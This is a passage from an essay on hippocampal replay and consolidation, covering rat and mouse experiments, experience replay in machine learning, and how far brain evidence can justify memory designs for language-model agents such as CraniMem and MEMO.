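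Recordings from pairs of cells can't show whether the hippocampus replays a whole path. Later recordings showed that it does, with place cells firing in roughly their original order but within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*.

If memory depends on replay, disrupting replay should impair memory. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) and *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) report that rats did worse on spatial tasks when experimenters disrupted ripples during rest after training. Ripples include activity other than replay, so these experiments test replay only indirectly.

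Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026), in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, ran a more demanding version. Over six to eight weeks, rats learned six pairs of flavours and places in an eight-armed maze. A flavour at the start indicated which arm held food. The experimenters then replaced three or all six of the flavours. The original pairs had taken about 16 sessions to learn, but the new ones took about one session of three tries per pair followed by a rest. Performance on the new pairs was close to chance before the rest and much better straight after it.

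In four other rats, a computer detected each ripple during the rest and triggered an electrical pulse that cut it short. These rats still remembered the unchanged pairs but failed to learn the new ones, even with two further sessions. When the pulse came 200 milliseconds late and left the ripple intact, they learned the new pairs after one session, so the pulse itself did not cause the failure. After an undisturbed night, the rats with disrupted ripples also did well on the new pairs, so the disruption had blocked the fast improvement without erasing the experience.

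Two of their findings complicate the 1995 theory. During the rest, cells for a new flavour and cells for its place began to fire together. The rat had met the flavour cue and the goal at different moments, so this was a new combination rather than a copy of an earlier sequence. Activity in the prefrontal cortex also came to reflect the new pairs within two days, which is quick for a system that supposedly learns slowly. This might be because the new pairs fitted a scheme that the rats already had. In the two-office network too, an example that agrees with the existing weights barely changes them, and so disturbs little of what the network has learned.

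Waking ripples seem to matter less in the short term. In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) had five rats remember for about a minute which four arms of a maze they had just visited. The rats completed 68% of trials without an error when pulses disrupted their ripples, 73% when the pulses were delayed and 72% with no pulses, differences well within chance. Two other tasks gave the same result. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suspect that waking replay affects memory only over hours or longer.

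McClelland and colleagues' theory calls for new memories to mix with old ones, and researchers have usually pictured this mixing as random. *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025) found a more orderly pattern in mice. During non-REM sleep, recent experiences dominated replay while the pupils were small, and older ones tended to return while the pupils were large. Disrupting ripples during the small-pupil periods impaired recall of recent memories, but disrupting them during the large-pupil periods had no effect on behaviour. The brain may thus keep new and old memories from interfering with each other partly by replaying them at different times within the same sleep.

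### New firing fields around a moved landmark

Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, suggest that replay has a different function, which is to write new memories for places the animal is not in. Some entorhinal cells fire when the animal is at a fixed distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. After an animal finds food, its brain could replay a path across the room and store a combination for each point, such as "here, and the food is three steps north". When the animal next visited one of those points, it would know which way to go without having learned the route.

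In their simulations, one replayed visit to each location was enough, even in random order. Under the older idea, that replay passes estimates of value from each place to its neighbour, learning needed many more visits unless the replay ran backwards along the best route. Repeated replays also helped by averaging out errors from noisy path integration. The simulations stored memories in an ordinary key-value dictionary, with the location as the key and the direction to the object as the value.

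Bakermans and colleagues tested the idea on existing recordings of rats that alternated between a fixed "home" well and wells at random locations. For each spike during a replay, they worked out the path from all the other cells, so that the cell's place field could not bias the result, and estimated where on that path the cell had fired. On average, the cell's firing increased at that spot after replays from the home well, but not after replays elsewhere. The effect remained for spots more than 50 cm from home.

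On the second day the home well had moved. If a cell represents "south-east of home", it should gain a field south-east of the new well and lose the one south-east of the old well. Among 651 cells, such changes were more common than expected by chance, and the cells that changed this way took part in more replays. A second dataset, in which doors in a four-room maze locked without warning, gave similar but weaker evidence, because the researchers could not decode replay directly from the recordings.

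These findings are correlational, since no one suppressed replay to see whether the new fields would fail to appear. The researchers also couldn't follow the same cells from one day to the next. The result is still unusually good evidence, because they published the prediction before testing it. It also bears on the dispute between O'Keefe and Rolls, because a cell that marks a place by its relation to a goal is useful for navigation, and in this account it gets that property by storing an association.

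### Memories that lose detail

Textbooks long described consolidation as a transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the cortex. In *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) found each premise behind that view inadequate. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, a 2026 review, describes a broader shift towards seeing consolidation as a change in the memories themselves.

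Mouse experiments support this. Carboncopies Foundation's *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry* (2025) describes work by Sangyoon Ko and colleagues, who labelled the hippocampal neurons that helped store a memory. Over time, the connections of these neurons changed, and the neurons became active in situations that only resembled the original one. The mice then behaved as if the memory applied there too. The change depended on new neurons growing in the hippocampus. Memories stayed precise when the researchers prevented that growth and became general sooner when they promoted it.

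So a memory can lose precision without leaving the hippocampus. Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, reached the same conclusion using fear memories, but both studies come from the same Toronto laboratory. Both are hard to reconcile with Winocur's finding that a short reminder made rats' week-old fear specific again. Perhaps rewiring changes which cues retrieve a memory but leaves some of its content intact.

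Carboncopies Foundation's *Reconstructing a new hippocampal engram for systems reconsolidation and remote memory updating* (2025) presents a study by Bo Lei and colleagues in which recalling an old memory that had come to depend on the cortex engaged the hippocampus again. Recalling old memories might therefore open them to change.

The claim that lasting memories consist of strengthened connections between neurons is also in question. In a study published in August 2026, Kazumasa Tanaka and colleagues put mice into artificial hibernation, which prunes many of these connections, and the mice's long-term memories survived. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* quotes Tanaka as saying that the architecture of the whole network seems to matter more than strong individual connections. Together, these findings do not overturn the division between fast and slow learning, but the relationship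 between the two is more complicated than the word "transfer" suggests.

### Replay in machines

In 1992 the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin proposed experience replay for reinforcement learning. The program saves each step it takes (what it saw, what it did, what reward followed and what came next) and trains on the saved steps repeatedly. DeepMind used this method in a program, announced in 2013, that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. The program kept its latest million or so steps in a buffer and trained on small random samples of them. Without the buffer, consecutive training examples would be nearly identical frames from one part of one game, and learning them would overwrite what the program had learned from other parts.

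The buffer is a good analogy for the hippocampus in purpose, because it does what McClelland and colleagues thought the hippocampus does for the cortex. But it returns exact records in random order, whereas the brain's replay compresses paths and seems to favour some experiences over others. In Bhattarai and Dragoi's rats, replay also produced combinations that had never occurred.

Language models already get interleaved learning during their main training, which mixes text from millions of sources. According to *MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), training a finished model on new documents can damage its older knowledge, general abilities and safety behaviour. *MEMO* also notes that this training is expensive to repeat, and that customers can't do it when a company keeps its model's weights private. Most developers therefore freeze the weights and put new information in an external store.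 The result has a slow learner and a fast store, as in the 1995 theory, but lacks the process that connects them. Mechanistic Mind's *Is Human Memory like RAG?* makes the same comparison and predicts that models will be trained during use once tasks become too long for retrieval to handle.

### Consolidating between sessions

Some systems now reorganise their stores in idle time. *CraniMem* (Mody, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) copies the biological scheme closely. It filters out incoming messages that look irrelevant to the current goal and puts the rest in a small buffer, where a language model rates each one for importance, surprise and emotion. At intervals, it multiplies each item's average rating by a bonus for things that come up often. It then moves items that score above a threshold into a knowledge graph and discards the others.

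Mody and colleagues tested this on 100 HotpotQA questions with several small language models, and then again after adding irrelevant notes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| System | F1, clean | F1, with distractors | Seconds per turn, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.095 | 0.068 | 59 |
| Mem0 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 10 |
| CraniMem | 0.323 | 0.312 | 112 |

CraniMem lost the least accuracy to distractors, but it was the slowest. Plain retrieval did so badly here that it is a weak comparison, yet its recall was slightly higher than CraniMem's (0.366 against 0.325 on clean input). The researchers did not test the system with replay switched off, so the input filter may account for most of the gain. HotpotQA's encyclopaedia questions are also an odd way to test memory that builds up over many sessions. The "cortex" in this design is a second external store, and the language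 model's weights never change.

*MEMO* trains a separate, smaller memory model on the stored material to protect the main model. A language model first turns the documents into questions and answers. It extracts facts, merges related ones, rewrites any question that makes no sense on its own, adds questions that describe a person or thing and ask for its name, and combines facts from several documents. The memory model learns these pairs. When a user asks a question, the main model breaks it into simpler ones, sends them to the memory model and reasons over the answers.

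Of everything these systems do, the last of those preparation steps is the most like the replay in Bhattarai and Dragoi's rats. From the notes about Priya's move and the August closure, it could produce the question "When is Priya's office closed?" and its answer before any user asked. The naming step addresses a known weakness of language models, which may learn that Priya works in Lisbon and still fail to name her when asked who works there. Quek and colleagues report strong results on three question sets, including MuSiQue, and lookups that need no more computation as the archive grows. The design moves the risk of forgetting to the memory model, which must still learn next month's notes without losing this month's.

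Summarising a store without any training has had mixed results. Compression hurt MemPalace, and merging notes may blur the order of events, but Hu and colleagues' descriptions of people helped as long as the model could still read the original sessions. The losses come mainly from replacing the original text. Keeping the original and adding a summary that points to it requires little except extra storage.

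### Whether text needs consolidating

Some of the brain's reasons for consolidating memories don't apply to a computer, because its stored notes don't fade or displace one another. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, mice also lost precision when they generalised, but a program can keep both the general rule and the exact wording.

A better reason to consolidate is that training on the same twenty notes once could take less compute than retrieving and reading them every day. This favours consolidating material that changes rarely and comes up often, such as a company's procedures. Priya's holiday is a poor candidate, because the information may be out of date by the time training finishes.

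Generalisation may matter more. If users correct the assistant fifty times about how to write addresses in different countries, the store contains fifty corrections, and each one helps only if a search retrieves it. Training could turn them into a habit that also covers countries nobody has mentioned, just as the two-office network learned a rule by seeing its examples in turn. It would take fewer resources for the model to write the rule into a file that it always reads. Mechanistic Mind warns that such files can grow very large, so this probably works best for a few dozen rules.

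Consolidation can both help and harm privacy. A program could distil a conversation into a general preference and then delete the transcript, which leaves less for a thief to steal. But if Priya asks the company to forget her, it can easily delete a note, while removing what a model has learned from that note is hard, particularly when many users share the model. A small memory model for each customer would make this easier, because the company could delete the whole model or retrain it from the remaining notes, though retraining would require the company to keep those notes.

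## What the brain evidence can and cannot justify in a design

Designers often defend part of a memory system by pointing to its counterpart in the brain. Lerma-Torres (2026) does this for a whole system in *Human-Like Lifelong Memory*, where a table pairs twelve principles from neuroscience and clinical psychology with parts of a proposed memory for language models. One row matches the brain's fast learning system with the context window and its slow learning system with a knowledge graph. Lerma-Torres calls this analogy "functional, not mechanistic", but it is loose even as a functional analogy, because a knowledge graph is not a slow learner like the cortex in McClelland and colleagues' theory.

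The table gives the evidence for each principle and the gap that principle would fill in existing systems, but not the reason to expect the brain's solution to fill that gap in a machine. The whole inference from brain to design depends on that reason.

### Which similarities count

In an argument from analogy, we know that two things are alike in some ways and that one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. The philosopher Mary Hesse (1966) set out such arguments in a table with a column for each thing, so that similarities run across the table and causes run down each column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the further feature, and rejected an analogy if the second thing lacked something essential to that link. For example,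 physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, but the analogy failed her test once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, can be created and destroyed.

Paul Bartha (2010) loosened these conditions. The link need not be causal, but it must be explicit, and no critical difference may break it in the new case. Both accounts give little weight to the number of similarities.

Pattern separation shows how this works. It helps the hippocampus because memories there share connections, so similar codes would interfere with one another.

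| | Hippocampus | Store of text notes | Memory in a network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds many similar items | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Items share connections | Yes | No | Yes |
| A new item can damage old ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Distinct codes should protect old items | Yes | Nothing to protect | Probably |

Like the hippocampus, a text store writes quickly, works as an index and records particular events. But it lacks the shared connections that make pattern separation useful. The argument for pattern separation is much stronger for systems such as Titans, which compress the past into weights.

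It also matters at which level a design resembles the brain. David Marr, whose 1971 theory of the hippocampus influenced later models, distinguished three levels for studying such a system: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at DeepMind expect lessons from the brain to transfer at the first two levels but not the third.

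Knowing that the brain solves a problem doesn't tell an engineer which algorithm to use. To find out when Priya's office is closed, for example, a program could walk a graph, search twice or read every note. Mechanistic Mind describes the hippocampus as basically RAG, because both match a cue against stored patterns. The comparison is fair as a description of the problem, but a vector database scores notes and returns copies of the best ones, while CA3 is thought to use a different algorithm, settling on one pattern through its own connections.

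### Four arguments from brain to machine

People who borrow from the hippocampus rely on four different arguments, often without saying which.

| Argument | What has to be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: a brain can do this, so a machine can | The ability doesn't depend on living tissue | Evidence that brains lack the ability, or that it needs something no machine can have |
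| Shared constraints: both face the same limits, so the same solution suits both | The machine has the limit, and the brain's mechanism is a response to it | A machine without the limit, or a cheaper way around it |
| Shared mathematics: the same calculation is best for both | Both have the same goal under the same assumptions, and nothing else does as well | A different goal, or an equally good alternative |
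| Convergence: trained networks reach the brain's solution unaided | Researchers did not build the solution in, and it appears under a wide range of settings | Networks that do the task equally well without it |

Hassabis and colleagues call the brain the only existing proof that human-level intelligence is possible, and say this makes it worth studying when the range of possible designs is vast. This possibility argument has the safest premise but the weakest conclusion, because proof that a goal is reachable doesn't show how to reach it. The argument is also weaker for abilities that machines already have, and they can already store what a user said last month in an ordinary file.

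Shared mathematics is easy to overrate, because a fact about one system carries over to another with the same formula only if it follows from that formula. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but no one would conclude that congruent lines do. Likewise, the links between attention and Hopfield networks, and between PageRank and the successor representation, show that two calculations match, but they don't show that either is the best one for a brain or an archive.

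Research on grid cells shows that the best solution depends heavily on the goal. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews theories about why a grid might be the best code. It reports that models that only have to encode position efficiently produce hexagonal grids whose axes point in different directions, and that the axes line up when the models must also do path integration. An archive of notes requires no path integration, so the reasons grids are optimal for a rat may not apply to it.

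Grid cells are also the usual example of convergence, since networks that learn to track position sometimes develop them, but the evidence suggests they don't do so unaided. The review notes that early networks often formed square grids, and that Whittington and colleagues built the separate grid modules into theirs. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), despite its title, reports hexagonal grids only when the network learned slowly and the researchers strictly capped the size of each update. When the simulated place cells covered only part of the arena, the network still learned its task very accurately but formed no clear grid.

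In *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), grids appeared when the network trained on batches of ten examples and became much rarer with larger batches. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) avoids an extra training goal by building a normalisation step into the network, but that step is still a designer's choice. According to the 2026 review, no one had reported a trained network that does path integration the way hand-built models of the brain do, with cells that respond to both position and direction. A network that matches the brain's firing pattern may therefore use a different algorithm.

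Ordinary language models are a fairer test of convergence, because no one designs what their units will do. Training produces induction heads, which behave somewhat like human recall, and Core Francisco Park and colleagues found a grid layout forming inside Llama as it read a random walk. But if training already produces such mechanisms, an engineer may gain little by building them in.

### Comparing the constraints

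The shared-constraints argument is the most useful of the four to a designer, because anyone can check its premise one constraint at a time.

| Constraint on an animal | Language model with a text store | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells and connections are noisy | Copies are exact | No |
| The number of connections limits capacity | A store can keep growing, but weights can't | Only to memory in weights |
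| Energy is scarce | Reading and training cost money | Partly |
| Movement signals arrive continuously | Text arrives in pieces, with no movement | No |
| One body is in one place | Many copies can run at once and open files in any order | No |
| Many events happen only once | A user may state a fact only once | Yes |
| Cues are incomplete | Questions omit or reword what the notes contain | Yes |
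| Working memory holds very little | The context window is finite, and filling it costs money | Partly |

Noise may help a brain as well as hinder it. Rolls suggests that the nearly random timing of neural firing lets thought jump to new ideas. If so, that is a reason to add randomness when a model generates text, but not when it looks up a date.

Energy affects learning more than it affects storage. Sangjun Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the hippocampus and general intelligence, points out that an animal can't eat a poisonous fruit hundreds of times to learn that it causes illness. It has to remember the first occasion and generalise from it. A program can fail millions of times in simulation, and its developers pay for the computing. It therefore faces much less of the pressure that, on Park's account, produced one-shot memory. The pressure returns when a program acts in the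 real world, where mistakes have serious consequences and situations rarely repeat.

Context windows are far larger than human working memory, but they are still limited. Lerma-Torres cites a 2025 study in which longer input alone cut performance by up to 85%, even when retrieval was perfect. Newer models may do better, but cost remains a constraint. In early 2026, reading a million tokens cost between $0.30 and $5.00, depending on the model.

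The two constraints that carry over fully, one-shot events and incomplete cues, call for a fast associative memory. A map with distances and directions is useful to an animal because the animal has a body and a stream of movement signals. A delivery robot has both, so the same argument could justify giving it a spatial map, but a chat assistant has neither. Storage formats already reflect this difference. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, gives cognitive maps as an example of the brain's long-term formats, whereas agents use text, graphs, weights and embeddings.

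### Neuroscience as inspiration and as validation

Hassabis and colleagues think neuroscience can suggest new AI algorithms and validate existing ones. If researchers find that the brain relies on a method engineers already have, they have a reason to keep working on that method even while it underperforms.

Some designs have drawn good inspiration from the brain. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that repeating specific actions that were rewarded before works especially well when an animal has little experience. In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues used this idea in a program that played Atari games. For each action, it stored the screens it had seen and the best return that had followed each one. On a new screen, it averaged the returns for the most similar stored screens and chose the action with the highest average. As the theory predicted, it did much better than standard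 deep networks early in training. The analogy meets Bartha's conditions because the method's advantage comes from lack of experience, which the animal and the program share.

Brain evidence helps justify elastic weight consolidation, a method for limiting catastrophic forgetting. In animals, learning enlarges some connections between neurons and makes them harder to change, and reversing these effects causes forgetting. The method similarly slows learning in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Brains and artificial networks both need this protection because their memories share connections.

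Hassabis and colleagues also say that theories of how the hippocampus and cortex interact directly inspired experience replay. Those theories may well have inspired DeepMind's use of the method, but Lin proposed it in 1992, three years before McClelland and colleagues published their theory.

Using brain evidence to validate a design is harder to defend. The brain may use an algorithm only because its hardware rules out better ones, so validation depends on the brain and the artificial system sharing constraints or mathematics. A team could also keep working indefinitely on a failing design because it resembles the brain. Hassabis and colleagues guard against this by treating biological plausibility as a guide and performance as the final test.

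### Whether an agent needs a hippocampus

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models working as agents over long periods need episodic memory. They imagine an assistant for Linux developers, who work with over 40 million lines of code and decades of discussion. They define episodic memory by five properties: it lasts, the agent can reason about it explicitly, it forms after one exposure, it records particular events, and it keeps their context, such as when and why they happened. The context window has the other four properties but doesn't last. RAG storage lasts but usually discards the context of events, and retraining the weights takes more than one example.

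These requirements are sensible, but they describe a problem, not an algorithm. A dated note that records who made a decision and why meets all five without a graph, grid or pattern separation. Pink and colleagues argue that external stores won't be enough because storage is expensive and stores will need to forget. For text, the storage argument is weak, because 40 million lines of 40 characters take up about 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Their better argument is that an agent should improve with experience, which may require moving lessons from the store into the weights.

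Sangjun Park goes much further and calls explicit memory modelled on the hippocampus the cornerstone of human-level AI. Park argues that language models learn gradually by correcting errors, as people do when they form habits, and lack the explicit memory that supports planning, reasoning and knowing what one knows. Park lists eight requirements for a module that would supply this memory, including sparse codes, pattern separation, pattern completion, forgetting, and learning that is not driven by error signals.

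Park's evidence that such memory is necessary comes mainly from lesions, including H.M.'s. Lesions provide causal evidence only about how people and animals work, and a machine might reach the same ability another way. They also don't show that human reasoning depends on a working hippocampus. H.M.'s IQ did not fall after his operation, and Park cites patients with hippocampal damage who kept their general knowledge and normal language.

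Progress in AI has also weakened part of the argument. Park considers it nearly impossible to solve high-level logical problems by statistical learning alone, yet acknowledges that language models do well on many mathematical benchmarks. Park also mentions AI's recent achievements in mathematics with formal proof systems, in which a computer checks every step. Park attributes these to the fact that checking takes few resources, which lets a model make many guesses, and expects weaknesses to show where checking takes many. Even if Park is right, this would show only that explicit memory is useful for certain tasks, not that it is the basis of intelligence in general.

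Park proposes a fair test. Developers could train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply. Success would be strong evidence that the model had explicit memory without a hippocampal module.

Park's objections to RAG vary in strength. One is that RAG must decide what to keep as soon as information arrives, while the hippocampus stores first and judges later. A program that saves every word, as MemPalace does, does the same as the hippocampus here. The objection is stronger for a device that sees and hears continuously, because turning everything into text in real time would take too much computing.

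Rolls emphasises that hippocampal recall recovers a particular event from part of it, whereas a language model predicts a likely next token from everything it has learned. He concludes that AI may have much to learn from the brain, but this difference doesn't show which method is better. A more serious problem for map-like designs is that, as Rolls notes, AI-based models of the hippocampus, including the transformer version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, imitate rodent place cells and path integration. Anyone who uses these models to justify a memory system for human conversations must also argue that findings in rodents apply to people, and the view cells in monkeys make that uncertain.

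### Whether scale and plain search are enough

Many engineers look beyond the brain for ideas. *Hippocampus* (2026), a paper on a memory module for agents, describes a prominent school that models agent memory on operating systems, the software that manages a computer's files and memory. One design from this school puts weights, temporary activations and text into a common format. This is also an argument from analogy, but it has an advantage over the brain analogy because a language model runs on a computer and so faces the trade-off between small, fast memory and large, slow memory that operating systems manage.

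Other engineers expect larger context windows and plain search to be enough. Refuting them would take a realistic task on which a structured memory succeeds and neither of those does at an acceptable price. Shutova and colleagues' longest problems come close to being such a task, but ordinary text files did best on them, and the main comparison left out long context. A failure of plain search therefore need not support a hippocampal design.

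### Borrowing experiments instead of parts

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) object to calling a component an artificial hippocampus merely because it takes part in retrieval. Jia and colleagues use the term "AI Hippocampus" in close to this sense. Salehjahromi and colleagues would transfer experimental methods between neuroscience and AI, but not anatomy. Researchers can change a model's weights, temporary activations or external store separately and rerun the same test, whereas those who record single neurons in people can rarely manipulate those neurons afterwards.

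Salehjahromi and colleagues mainly want experiments on language models to suggest experiments on brains. For example, if an outdated fact remained detectable inside a model after the model had switched to the new answer, researchers could test whether people also reactivate the old memory first. Their proposal gives engineers no reason to prefer one memory design over another, but the standards researchers use to test a change to a model would suit memory systems well. They check whether the change worked, whether it holds when the question is reworded, whether it lasts, and whether it leaves unrelated knowledge unchanged.

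A designer could test a memory system by adding one note that Priya has moved from the Lisbon office to Oslo, asking about her office in several wordings, and then asking about everyone who stayed in Lisbon. A flat store might return her old office because the old note matches the question better. A graph might list all her Lisbon colleagues under Oslo if it updated the shared "Lisbon office" node instead of Priya's link to it.
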